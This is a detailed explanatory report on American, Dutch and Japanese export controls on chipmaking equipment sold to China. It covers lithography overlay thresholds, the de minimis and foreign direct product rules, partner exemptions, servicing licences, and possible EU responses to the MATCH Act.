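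| Etching | October 2023, expanded in 2024 | No entry on the national list | July 2023 (3 entries) |
| Cleaning | October 2023, expanded in December 2024 | April 2025 (2 entries) | July 2023 (3 entries) |
| Inspection and measurement | EUV photomasks since October 2023; wafers since December 2024 | Wafers since April 2025 (2 entries) | Photomasks since July 2023 (1 entry) |

The Japanese counts come from the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. One more entry, for annealing (heat treatment), brings the total to 23. METI has since made small additions, such as the electron microscope it proposed adding in 2024.

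The American list is the longest. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, entry 3B001 alone has 18 descriptions of deposition equipment, and 3B993 adds four. The American list also covers ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the wafer to change its electrical properties. The Dutch national list has no entries for implantation, annealing or etching. That omission has little effect because American, Japanese and Chinese companies together have about 99% of the dry etching market, which leaves Dutch companies with almost nothing to sell.

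Wafer inspection is a more significant difference. According to CSIS, the inspection equipment on Japan's 2023 list is for photomasks. The United States and the Netherlands now also control machines that inspect wafers for defects.

### How one constant brought in immersion machines

The old Wassenaar threshold for lithography was a smallest feature of 45 nanometres, and immersion machines escaped it because the formula gave them about 50. The American and Dutch lists keep both the formula and the 45-nanometre threshold but change the constant K from 0.35 to 0.25. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, the calculation becomes:

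0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The same machine is now well inside the threshold. The new value, 0.25, is also easier to defend technically because it is the physical limit for printing dense lines in one exposure, while the old value, 0.35, reflected what a fab would ordinarily achieve.

The change also separates immersion from dry lithography. With light of 193 nanometres and a K of 0.25, a machine needs an aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nanometres, but a lens that works in air can't have an aperture above 1. So no dry machine using this light meets the description, and krypton fluoride and i-line machines fall further short because their wavelengths are longer. The formula still doesn't account for multiple patterning, so Patel's objection applies to the new lists as well.

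Immersion machines all use the same light, and their apertures hardly vary, so the formula gives nearly the same result for new and old models. The lists instead separate them by "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer. Overlay matters most in multiple patterning. For a 20-nanometre line, an error of 2.4 nanometres is 12% of the width, and an error of 1.5 nanometres is 7.5%.

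The two governments use the same overlay values:

- At 1.50 nanometres or less, the machine falls under 3B001 in the United States and, since November 2025, under the EU's common list. The ASML 2050i and 2100i are in this group.
- Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, it falls under 3B993 in the United States and the Dutch national list. This group includes the 1970i and 1980i.
- Above 2.40 nanometres, neither description applies.

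The Dutch government added the middle group in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), on the grounds that these machines "can also be relevant" to making advanced chips. This implies that the government had come to see its 2023 threshold as too narrow.

A precise threshold gives companies an incentive to sell a machine just below it and improve it later. BIS therefore lists equipment that brings an immersion machine's overlay down to a controlled level, and anything that raises a controlled machine's output of wafers per hour by more than 1%. The Dutch list has an almost identical entry on wafers per hour but no separate one for improving overlay.

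According to CSIS, the lithography entries in Japan's rule cover argon fluoride deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and more advanced ones. Argon fluoride lasers produce light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

### How closely does the Dutch list follow the American one?

The December 2024 American rule introduced an entry for machines that inspect wafers for defects. It covers equipment that handles wafers of at least 300 millimetres and can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, if it also has at least one of four features:

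- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nanometres;
- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better;
- a "cold field emission" electron source;
- two or more electron beams.

Six weeks later, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) listed the same equipment in Dutch with the same numbers. Most of the deposition entries it added also have American counterparts with matching figures. For example, the Dutch and American rules both cover machines that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time, with a metal source above 75 °C and a hydrogen-containing gas at a pressure of at least 30 torr.

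The Dutch government also revised its older entries to match the American list. In 2023, its entry for epitaxy machines, which grow crystalline silicon on the wafer, set three conditions, including one about keeping a vacuum or inert gas between steps. The 2025 version covers more machines because it requires only a pre-cleaning chamber and a growth temperature of 685 °C or lower, the same two conditions as the American list.

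The Dutch and American lists differ slightly. The American list covers any machine that removes oxide from a wafer by a dry process before the next step, but the Dutch list covers only those with several chambers or stations. The Dutch list also omits stand-alone machines that measure the shape of a wafer before lithography. The lists are otherwise too similar for the two governments to have written them independently, so a Dutch company has little reason to complain that its government set stricter technical thresholds than its American competitors face.

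Several countries have adopted the same entries for a separate set of controls. On 6 September 2024, the day the Dutch government published its controls on older immersion machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The full title describes the measures as consistent with those of "international partners". The American list now includes 3B903 for electron microscopes that image chips, 3B904 for machines that test wafers at very low temperatures, and 3C907 to 3C909 for highly purified silicon and germanium. The Dutch government used the same five numbers in a supplementary regulation, and all five have since moved to the EU list. With Wassenaar blocked, like-minded countries have in effect been writing a common list without it.

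The coordinated set also includes two kinds of etching machine. One removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than it removes silicon. Fabs need this ability to make the newest transistors, in which the gate that controls the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon on all sides. The other combines pulsed power, fast gas valves and fine control of the wafer's temperature. BIS requires a licence to export either kind to any country, though exporters can use an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

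### Which sales need a licence?

For most machines in 3B001, including EUV and the newer immersion models, the United States requires a licence for sales to Macau and the D:5 countries. A sale to China therefore needs a licence whatever the fab makes, while a sale to Taiwan doesn't need one on this ground. Whether officials grant the licence depends on who owns the fab. Under the October 2022 policy, as CSIS describes it, they apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned companies and judge case by case when a fab in China belongs to a company from a trusted country. Soon after the rules came out, the Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep buying equipment for their fabs in China. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the government would probably cap how advanced those fabs could become.

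BIS controls 3B993 machines for "regional stability" but not for national security, whereas it controls 3B001 machines for both. The 3B993 entry refers exporters to a separate paragraph of the regulations for the licence requirement, and to rules on certain Entity List companies and on Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Two immersion machines whose overlay differs by a fraction of a nanometre can therefore come under different American rules.

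The remaining ordinary machines, in entries 3B991 and 3B992, don't need a licence for China under the list itself. But an American company still needs one to sell them to an advanced Chinese fab, because of the end-use control.

A Dutch exporter needs a licence for every destination outside the European Union. The exporter applies to Dutch customs and must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can revoke it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of "national foreign and security policy". This last ground is broad enough to cover the partial revocation that ASML disclosed in January 2024, when nobody had accused the company of breaking any conditions.

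The volume of paperwork is small. In 2023 the ministry expected 24 applications at first and then 20 a year. For the older immersion machines, it expected nine at first and then five a year. It put the annual cost to companies at no more than €54,000 for the original list and €25,000 for the older machines. These figures cover only the administrative work, not sales lost through refusals.

Japan's requirement applies to all destinations, but the procedure varies. An exporter needs METI's individual permission for a sale to China but can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). The difference is that officials normally screen each transaction, but a company with good internal controls can apply for a "bulk licence" that covers many sales at once, according to Hogan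 Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

Neither the Dutch regulation nor METI's list sets a presumption for or against Chinese buyers. The Dutch explanatory note says only that officials need to check the end user and end use in advance. This suggests case-by-case review, which officials could tighten without announcing the change.

Dutch exporters can also check whether they are likely to get a licence before they commit to a sale, by filing a trial application, known as a *sondage*, on a form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs authority. A company that gets a discouraging answer may never apply formally, so a count of refused licences could make Dutch policy look more lenient than it is.

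### Three sales to China

The following examples concern Chinese-owned fabs. The "ordinary" fab makes 28-nanometre chips and the "advanced" fab makes 14-nanometre chips.

Suppose both fabs want ASML's 2100i immersion machine. It uses 193-nanometre light, has a smallest feature of about 36 nanometres by the new formula, and has an overlay below 1.50 nanometres. ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell it to either fab. The regulation doesn't distinguish between the fabs, so the licensing decision depends on unpublished policy. The evidence suggests the Dutch government would refuse both. The three governments agreed to stop sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and the Dutch government withdrew part of an existing licence for this model. An American company selling a machine of this class would face a presumption of denial at both fabs.

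If the fabs order a 1980i instead, which has an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, ASML again needs a Dutch licence for either sale. This time the ordinary fab will probably get its machine. According to the Dutch technology site Computable, ASML expected the 2024 change to leave its revenue unaffected, so it presumably expected the government to allow sales to ordinary Chinese fabs. The advanced fab will probably not get one, because the government took over an American restriction aimed at advanced production. Both predictions are inferences from how ASML and the Dutch government have behaved, since the rule's text treats the two fabs alike.

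**An atomic layer deposition machine from ASM International.** A transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, contains a thin "work function metal" that sets the voltage at which it switches. In FinFETs this metal has to coat the top and both sides of a narrow fin evenly, which is a good use for atomic layer deposition. The American and EU lists cover a machine for this job if it meets all of these conditions:

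- It has more than one metal source, including one for aluminium.
- The vessel that holds the source chemical can operate above 30 °C.
- It can deposit titanium aluminium carbide.
- The resulting metal can have a work function above 4.0 electronvolts.

The original Dutch threshold for the vessel was 45 °C. The government lowered it to 30 °C in 2024, which brought in more machines.

ASM International needs a licence to sell such a machine to either fab. The machine would directly help the advanced fab make the chips that the controls are meant to prevent, so officials are likely to refuse the licence. The ordinary fab has less use for the machine, so if it requested one, officials might suspect that it planned to make more advanced chips or pass the machine on.

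A simpler atomic layer deposition machine matches no entry, so the list does not require ASM International to get a licence to sell it to either fab. The Dutch government could still intervene under the EU's provisions on weapons of mass destruction and military use, but making a 14-nanometre chip does not in itself trigger them. An American competitor could sell an equivalent machine freely to the ordinary fab, but would face a presumption of denial for a sale to the advanced one.

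**A Tokyo Electron etching machine.** This example is a dry etching machine with pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in 250 milliseconds and a wafer holder with 24 separately controlled heating or cooling elements. It falls under the American entry 3B001, whose limits are a switching time below 300 milliseconds and at least 20 elements. An American company that made this machine would need a licence to sell it to either Chinese fab. A simpler model with 400-millisecond valves and 12 elements would fall under 3B993, whose limits are 500 milliseconds and 10 elements.

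Tokyo Electron has to compare its machine with the descriptions in Japan's list. If the machine matches one of the three etching entries, the company needs METI's individual permission to sell it to either fab. METI has published no rule that favours the ordinary fab, though the aims of the agreement make permission more likely there. If the machine matches none of the three entries, Japan's list does not stop a sale to either fab.

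It is less clear whether Japan's list covers the simpler model. CSIS's 2023 finding that Japan's restrictions aligned with the American ones predates 3B993, which BIS created some 17 months after Japan's list took effect. Tokyo Electron needs no Japanese licence to sell the simpler model to the advanced fab unless an existing Japanese entry covers it or METI has added one that does. American law may still apply if Washington claims authority over the machine because of the American technology or parts in it.

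## How can American law govern a machine built abroad?

American export rules apply to goods as well as companies. A part made in Ohio stays under them wherever it goes, and a machine built in Japan can come under them because of what it contains or how it was made. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the rules' scope, sets out two main ways they can cover a foreign-built machine. The de minimis rule is based on the machine's American content, and the foreign direct product rule is based on the American technology used to make it.

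A machine that meets either test is "subject to" the regulations, but whether its seller needs a licence depends on further provisions about the machine, the buyer and the place of export. The United States claims authority over almost every advanced Dutch or Japanese machine bound for China but currently requires no licence for most of them.

### Measuring American content

For a sale to China, the de minimis test works like this:

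1. The seller adds up the value of the machine's "controlled" American content. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, this means items that would need a licence or a licence exception if shipped to China on their own. Most ordinary parts don't count.
2. The seller divides that sum by the value of the whole machine.
3. If the result is above 25%, the machine is subject to American rules. For countries under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran, the limit is 10%.
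4. If the result is lower, the seller checks whether BIS has set the limit for this type of sale at zero.

ASML's EUV machine had stayed under the 25% limit on American content. In 2023 BIS set the limit at zero for older immersion machines, such as the 1980i, when they were going to a fab that makes advanced logic chips, so even a small amount of American content brought them under American law.

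This zero limit does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. A footnote in the regulations records that Japan and the Netherlands have both done so. The Dutch government therefore removed the basis for this American claim when it listed the 1970i and 1980i in September 2024. It did not also have to promise to refuse the same sales.

### Tracing American technology

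The foreign direct product rule applies regardless of the value of the parts. It has several versions, including one for Russia and one for supercomputers in China. In December 2024, BIS added two for chipmaking equipment.

The equipment version covers the more advanced machines, including EUV, the newer immersion models and many deposition and etching machines. A machine is subject to American rules if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

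1. Is it one of the listed types?
2. Does it have an American origin in at least one of three senses? It may be the direct product of certain American technology or software. It may come from a factory whose essential equipment is the product of such technology. Or it may contain a part, such as a chip, that came from a factory of that kind.
3. Does the seller know, or have reason to know, that it is going to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo?

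The other version, the footnote 5 rule, uses much the same tests of origin but covers less advanced chipmaking machines and applies to particular buyers instead of whole countries. These include companies that BIS marks with a "footnote 5" on the Entity List because they make advanced chips or might help make them. The current rule also covers sites in China that produce advanced logic chips or DRAM, whether or not their owners are on the list.

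Both versions of the test reach widely because of the part about chips, which every modern machine contains. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that any chip can be presumed to come from a factory that uses them. A single chip is therefore a "red flag", which the seller must resolve before shipping the machine. That requires evidence that American technology played no relevant part in making the chip, and few equipment makers could trace their components that far.

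BIS also set new de minimis limits of zero for machines that contain an American-made chip. Without them, the controls might have covered a machine with a chip from Taiwan but not one with a chip from Texas.

The bureau acted because Chinese buyers had continued to purchase foreign machines that depended on American technology. But it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which sell most of those machines.

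### The exempt countries

Under BIS's *Part 742*, a company that exports an advanced machine from any of 33 countries doesn't need an American licence if the December 2024 rules are the only reason American law applies to the machine. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists the countries: every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The exemption doesn't cover companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The footnote 5 rule has a similar exemption.

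Countries that are not named can qualify for the exemption by adopting "equivalent" controls, which means listing the same machine and applying the same licensing policy as the United States. The 33 named countries, including Japan, do not have to meet this condition. Japan could approve a sale that the United States would refuse, or leave a machine off its list, and its companies would still be exempt.

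BIS said it chose these countries because their governments belong to international export-control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal power to control the most important equipment. This explains why the list leaves out Taiwan, which is not a Wassenaar member, but not why it leaves out South Korea, which is. The list matches Country Group A:5, an existing BIS group of close partners, without Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey. Of those four, only South Korea has a sizeable chip equipment industry, so BIS probably wanted to keep some control over its companies.

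The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands followed reported American threats in 2024. BIS wrote the exemptions into its own regulations and can remove them without either government's consent. The MATCH Act would require it to do so in some circumstances.

### The licence exception for partners

A similar-sounding but separate provision, License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), applies to the items, such as the two kinds of etching machine, that have needed an American licence for every destination since September 2024. BIS created it for countries that have adopted equivalent technical controls on those items, because it would have been pointless to make an American company apply for a licence for each shipment there.

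Countries qualify for License Exception IEC item by item. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a table dated 2 December, lists Japan as eligible for two types of advanced etching machine from 6 September and for chip-imaging electron microscopes from 17 September. It lists the Netherlands as eligible for all of these from 2 December. The Netherlands is also eligible for machines that test wafers at very low temperatures, for which Japan is not listed. The table does not include South Korea or Taiwan.

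The exception covers trade to and among the listed partners, so companies cannot use it to sell to China. For these worldwide controls, BIS applies a presumption of denial to China and a presumption of approval to close partners that don't yet qualify. By matching the controls, a government reduces its companies' paperwork.

### One machine with one American-designed chip

Suppose a Japanese company builds an advanced etching machine worth $5 million. Its only American part is a $50 control chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. The buyer is a Chinese fab that makes 14-nanometre chips and is listed with a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List.

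**De minimis rule.** Even if the chip counts as controlled content, it makes up only 0.001% of the machine's value ($50 of $5,000,000), far below the 25% limit. The zero limit for machines with American chips doesn't apply either, because a chip made in Taiwan generally isn't of American origin, no matter where it was designed. If the chip had been made in Texas, the machine would probably have been subject to American controls under this rule.

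Under the foreign direct product rule, the machine is subject to American export controls because it is of a listed type, is going to China, and contains a chip that BIS presumes was made with American-derived equipment. Replacing the chip with a Japanese design would not change this, because the test depends on the equipment in the chip factory, regardless of the designer's nationality.

Under the exemption, the company needs no American licence, and Japan's trade ministry decides whether to allow the $5 million sale. Without it, the $50 component would require the company to apply to BIS, which would start from a presumption of denial for an advanced Chinese-owned fab.

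A Dutch machine of the same kind would get the same results. The outcome changes with the place of export, because the exemption depends on where the exporter is located. The table shows who needs an American licence to sell to this fab under the December 2024 requirements, assuming the machine contains a chip of the same kind.

| Exporter | Advanced machine | Machine in the 3B993 group | Ordinary machine |
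|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or Japanese company, from home | No | No | No |
| South Korean company, from home | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No |
| Dutch or Japanese company, from Taiwan | Yes, unless Taiwan has equivalent controls | Yes | No |
| Taiwanese or American company, from Taiwan | Yes, unless Taiwan has equivalent controls | Yes | Yes |

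In practice, the rules most affect suppliers in places such as Taiwan and the overseas factories of American companies. BIS eased this slightly in the footnote 5 rule, under which it considers an application case by case if a foreign machine that does the same job needs no American licence. An exporter in Taiwan could, for example, cite a competing Japanese machine that is exempt.

The exemption also has gaps for Dutch and Japanese companies. It does not cover a machine with more than 25% controlled American content, and an older version of the foreign direct product rule, written for Huawei and its affiliates, has no list of exempt countries.

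### How Washington could make a foreign company comply

If the exemptions disappeared, the US government would still have to get companies in Veldhoven or Tokyo to obey. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for selling a $60 million lithography machine would therefore be $120 million. Wilful violations are crimes, and individuals can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison. BIS has already enforced the foreign direct product rule against the disk-drive maker Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. But Seagate runs much of its business from California, so it could not ignore an American regulator.

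Losing access to American goods can hurt a company more than a fine. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in anything subject to the regulations. After BIS issued one against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The order was lifted that July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. ChinaTalk lists asset seizure as another possible penalty.

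Washington could also control components without claiming jurisdiction over the finished machine. ASML gets light sources for its lithography machines from Cymer, a company it owns in San Diego. The United States has clear authority over exports from San Diego, and could license a light source on the condition that ASML not put it in a machine for a particular Chinese fab. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), a House version of the MATCH Act, explicitly mentions this method. Its examples of equipment and components that might be chokepoints include deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place.

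BIS can also move quickly against a single company by notifying it directly that a foreign-made item is subject to the rules and needs a licence. Officials may do this orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. Under Baumgartner's text, BIS would send such letters to the chief executives of foreign equipment makers, with a description of the penalties.

American officials cannot raid an office in the Netherlands on their own authority, and BIS's regulations commit its staff to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. BIS would often need help from the Dutch or Japanese government to find out where a machine went, and a government that opposed the American rule would have little reason to help.

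The greater limit is that American chipmakers need these suppliers. ASML has no rival in EUV, and Tokyo Electron has few in coater/developers. A denial order that stopped either company from building machines would soon hurt fabs in Arizona and Oregon. A narrower threat, such as withholding parts for machines bound for a few Chinese fabs, is more believable. But repeated use would give foreign companies a reason to design their machines without American parts. That would weaken the pressure the United States can apply through components, though it would not overcome the presumption about chips.

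Allies have defied American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers this a loose parallel, because the Netherlands and Japan have been negotiating over chip equipment for years, while the United States issued the pipeline order with little consultation.

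### Is it lawful?

International law separates the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may enforce its law on another state's territory only with that state's permission. It has more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but it normally needs a recognised connection: the conduct takes place partly on its territory, has substantial effects there, involves its nationals or threatens its essential security.

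BIS argues mainly that advanced chips help China build weapons, and that equipment that could not exist without American technology should face the same limits as equipment from the United States. Companies that license American designs often accept conditions on re-export, so they can hardly claim surprise. Supporters can also point out that, according to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly allowed Washington to use the rule against the smuggling of banned machines through other countries. Allowing that use does not amount to consenting to a rule that overrides their own licensing decisions.

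The main objection is that goods have no nationality. The European Community argued this in its formal protest over the pipeline in 1982, and a Dutch court ruled similarly that September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver seismic sensors bound for the Soviet Union because of the American embargo. The court in The Hague ordered it to deliver. The court considered the company Dutch because it was incorporated under Dutch law, and did not accept that the sale threatened American security or affected the United States directly enough for American law to apply. This was an interim ruling by one national court, but it concerned a company with an American parent, which is a closer tie to the United States than ASML or Tokyo Electron has.

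The security argument also has no obvious limit. If a state may control any sale that might strengthen a rival's military, it could claim authority over almost any industrial sale in the world. China could make the same argument about products that contain its rare earths.

The strength of the American claim therefore depends on how closely the product is connected to the United States. The claim is strong for a light source leaving San Diego and fairly strong for a machine built from licensed American designs. It is weak for the Japanese etching machine in the example, whose only link to the United States is that someone probably used an American tool to make one of the chips inside it. Because of the exemptions, the United States has not had to test this weakest claim against the allies most likely to contest it.

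### Could the EU fight back?

*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a Reuters report on how the Dutch government plans to respond if the MATCH Act becomes law. The government would ask Washington not to enforce the act and would work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures. The EU has two legal instruments it might use, neither of which is available to Japan.

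The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. It covers only the laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission could add the American equipment rules or the MATCH Act to the annex if neither the European Parliament nor the member governments objected.

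If the EU's blocking statute covered American export controls, ASML would break EU law by obeying Washington and could lose its American parts by refusing. The Commission can allow a company to comply when refusing would cause serious harm, and ASML would have a good case for that permission. The statute did little for European companies in Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018. The Commission updated the statute's annex to cover those sanctions that summer, but many large companies left anyway because the American market mattered more to them.

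The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, fits the dispute better. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to push the EU or a member state into a particular decision. An American law that set a deadline for the Netherlands to tighten its controls, and otherwise imposed American controls on Dutch companies, would come close to that definition. The case against the December 2024 rules is weaker while the Dutch exemption lasts.

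The instrument lets the EU retaliate, for example with tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, in the hope that the other government backs down, but it does not shield a company from American law. A qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has taken place, so the Dutch would need governments with no equipment industry of their own to risk a trade conflict over ASML. The process is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, the member states have about two more to decide, and negotiations follow. *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the version of the act in the American defence bill gives allies 150 days. The instrument also covers threats, so the EU could begin before the 150 days started.

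## What may Dutch and Japanese companies still do that American ones may not?

Because of the American exemptions, ASML and Tokyo Electron answer mainly to their own governments for what they do in China. Those governments restrict the sale of advanced machines roughly as the United States does, but they are less strict about repairs, parts and who the buyer is. For example, an engineer from Tokyo Electron can repair an etching machine in a Chinese fab that makes 14-nanometre chips, while an engineer from Lam Research would need an American licence to do the same and would almost certainly not get one.

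### American companies and American citizens

The end-use control that bars American companies from selling ordinary machines to an advanced Chinese fab also bars them from sending it replacement valves or software updates. When the rule came out in October 2022, Lam Research and KLA pulled their staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory.

A separate rule, introduced in October 2022, requires "US persons" to have a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if no American goods are involved. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. Support includes shipping or servicing equipment and helping someone else do so. Within days of the rule's introduction, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

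A year later, BIS exempted from this rule individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American citizen employed by ASML can therefore work on a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese fab again, but cannot do the same job for a Chinese employer. The exemption does not cover American companies themselves.

### What servicing involves

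Chipmaking machines need continual servicing. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace parts. In a lithography machine, the laser's discharge chamber wears out and the stage that carries the wafer drifts out of alignment. In an etching machine, the plasma that cuts the wafer also erodes the inside of the chamber, so engineers regularly replace its liners and rings. The machines' software also needs updating when the fab changes its process.

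Chinese fabs can handle routine maintenance themselves but still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults and repair major components, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

The same article gives an estimate of how many of ASML's immersion machines Chinese fabs had acquired by early 2026:

| Model | Machines |
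|---|---|
| 2050i and 2100i | 28 |
| 1980i | about 270 |
| 1970i and earlier | about 45 |
| Total | about 343 |

The estimate is a sum of past imports, so some of these machines may no longer be running. It also excludes dry lithography and measuring machines, which are far more numerous. ASML's China president said the company had about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines installed in the country in late 2023, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023).

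Servicing and upgrading machines is lucrative. ASML earned €3.29 billion from it worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about 28% of its revenue. Tokyo Electron's equivalent business brought in ¥626 billion in the year to March 2026, 16% more than the year before, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

Neither company's figure is for China alone. ChinaTalk writes that servicing in China provides as much as 25% of a company's income, but that can't be right for ASML, because nearly all of its service revenue would have to come from China. If China's share of ASML's servicing matched its 23% share of machine sales that quarter, servicing in China would bring in roughly €760 million a quarter, or 6–7% of total revenue. This is consistent with a Bank of America estimate that ASML would lose 14–15% of its revenue if it could neither sell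 immersion machines to China nor service them, since servicing alone must account for less.

### Dutch and Japanese conditions on servicing

The Dutch government regulates servicing but has not banned it. In September 2024, when it took over the licensing of the two older immersion models, its foreign ministry said that ASML needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it has already sold, the trade journal AJOT reported. The Taipei Times (2024) quoted the ministry as saying that the requirement covers "parts, software and technology developed specially for this equipment".

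On the import estimate above, at least 298 of the 343 immersion machines are models covered by this requirement. The Dutch government could therefore cut off most of the ASML parts and software that immersion machines in China need by refusing licences, without passing a new law.

It reportedly came close to doing so. In August 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government would let ASML's licences to service and supply parts for its best immersion machines in China expire at the end of the year. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (Van Gerven, 2024) described this as giving in to American pressure. But two weeks later the ministry indicated that it planned no additional restrictions on servicing, and ASML was still servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs in 2026. The government must have renewed at least some of the licences or issued new ones. It has not published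 their terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they exclude particular fabs or types of repair.

Export licences are also a poor way to control labour. A Chinese engineer who lives in Shanghai and recalibrates a machine with tools and parts already in China exports nothing from the Netherlands. Refusing licences would cut off ASML's parts, software and technical data, which would affect the engineers' work as their stocks ran down.

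Japan's conditions are harder to determine. Its 2023 amendment covers programs designed for the listed machines, so Tokyo Electron presumably needs METI's permission to send some software updates. But Japan does not forbid the company's engineers from working in advanced Chinese fabs.

### Parts for fabs and parts for toolmakers

Companies that assemble chipmaking machines buy many of the hardest-to-make parts from specialists. Fabs need these parts as spares, and Chinese toolmakers need them to build machines that would replace the foreign ones.

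| Part | What it does | Main suppliers outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Produces the laser light for deep ultraviolet lithography | Cymer (United States, owned by ASML), Gigaphoton (Japan) |
| Projection optics | Shrink the pattern on the photomask and focus it on the wafer | Carl Zeiss SMT (Germany) for ASML; Nikon (Japan) for its own machines |
| Radio-frequency power generator | Creates and controls the plasma in etching and some deposition machines | Advanced Energy and MKS (United States), Daihen and Kyosan (Japan) |
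| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer flat with an electric charge and helps to control its temperature | Shinko Electric, NGK and TOTO (Japan) |

Each of these parts limits how well the machine performs. If the power generator's output wavers, the etching machine cuts too deep in one place and too shallow in another. If the chuck cools the wafer unevenly, the wafer's edge etches at a different rate from its centre.

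The United States requires a licence for American parts going to an advanced Chinese fab, whoever installs them. Going by the wording of the end-use control, this includes a laser module that Cymer ships from San Diego for a Dutch machine, so ASML may service advanced fabs but may not supply them with American-made spares without a licence. The United States also requires a licence for parts on its control list that a Chinese company would use to develop or produce chipmaking equipment.

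The Dutch and Japanese lists mainly describe finished machines. The Dutch licence requirement for servicing covers parts made specially for a listed machine, but a chuck or a generator that fits many machines is usually on neither list. So a Japanese supplier can sell one to a Chinese toolmaker unless the government connects the sale to weapons.

Chinese toolmakers appear to rely on components that Japanese companies may still sell them. Slashdot, summarising news reports from July 2026, describes new immersion lithography machines from Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, a state-backed start-up. Most of their components are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have held back production. Japan already requires licences for finished machines, so a control on those few Japanese parts might delay China's lithography programme more than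 another restriction on the machines would.

### Three ways to screen a buyer

American rules restrict buyers by name, through the Entity List, and by what they make, through the end-use control. Each Entity List entry states which goods need a licence and how officials will treat applications. Under the end-use control, the seller is responsible for finding out whether its customer makes advanced chips.

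Entity List restrictions are sometimes only partial. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 but at first applied a presumption of denial only to items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. It reviewed other licence applications case by case, so SMIC could still buy a great deal of American equipment.

The Netherlands has no public list of Chinese chipmakers to which its companies may not sell. Officials examine the buyer when considering a licence for goods on the Dutch control list. For unlisted goods, they rely on the "catch-all" power in Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, to military equipment. The government uses this power by notifying the exporter, and an exporter that already knows of such a use has to report it.

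Japan has a similar catch-all power. To support it, METI publishes a Foreign End User List of organisations that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. A Japanese company must apply for a licence to sell to one of them, even for an ordinary industrial product, unless it is clear that the product won't be used for such weapons. In October 2025 Japan also widened its catch-all controls on goods that could contribute to conventional weapons.

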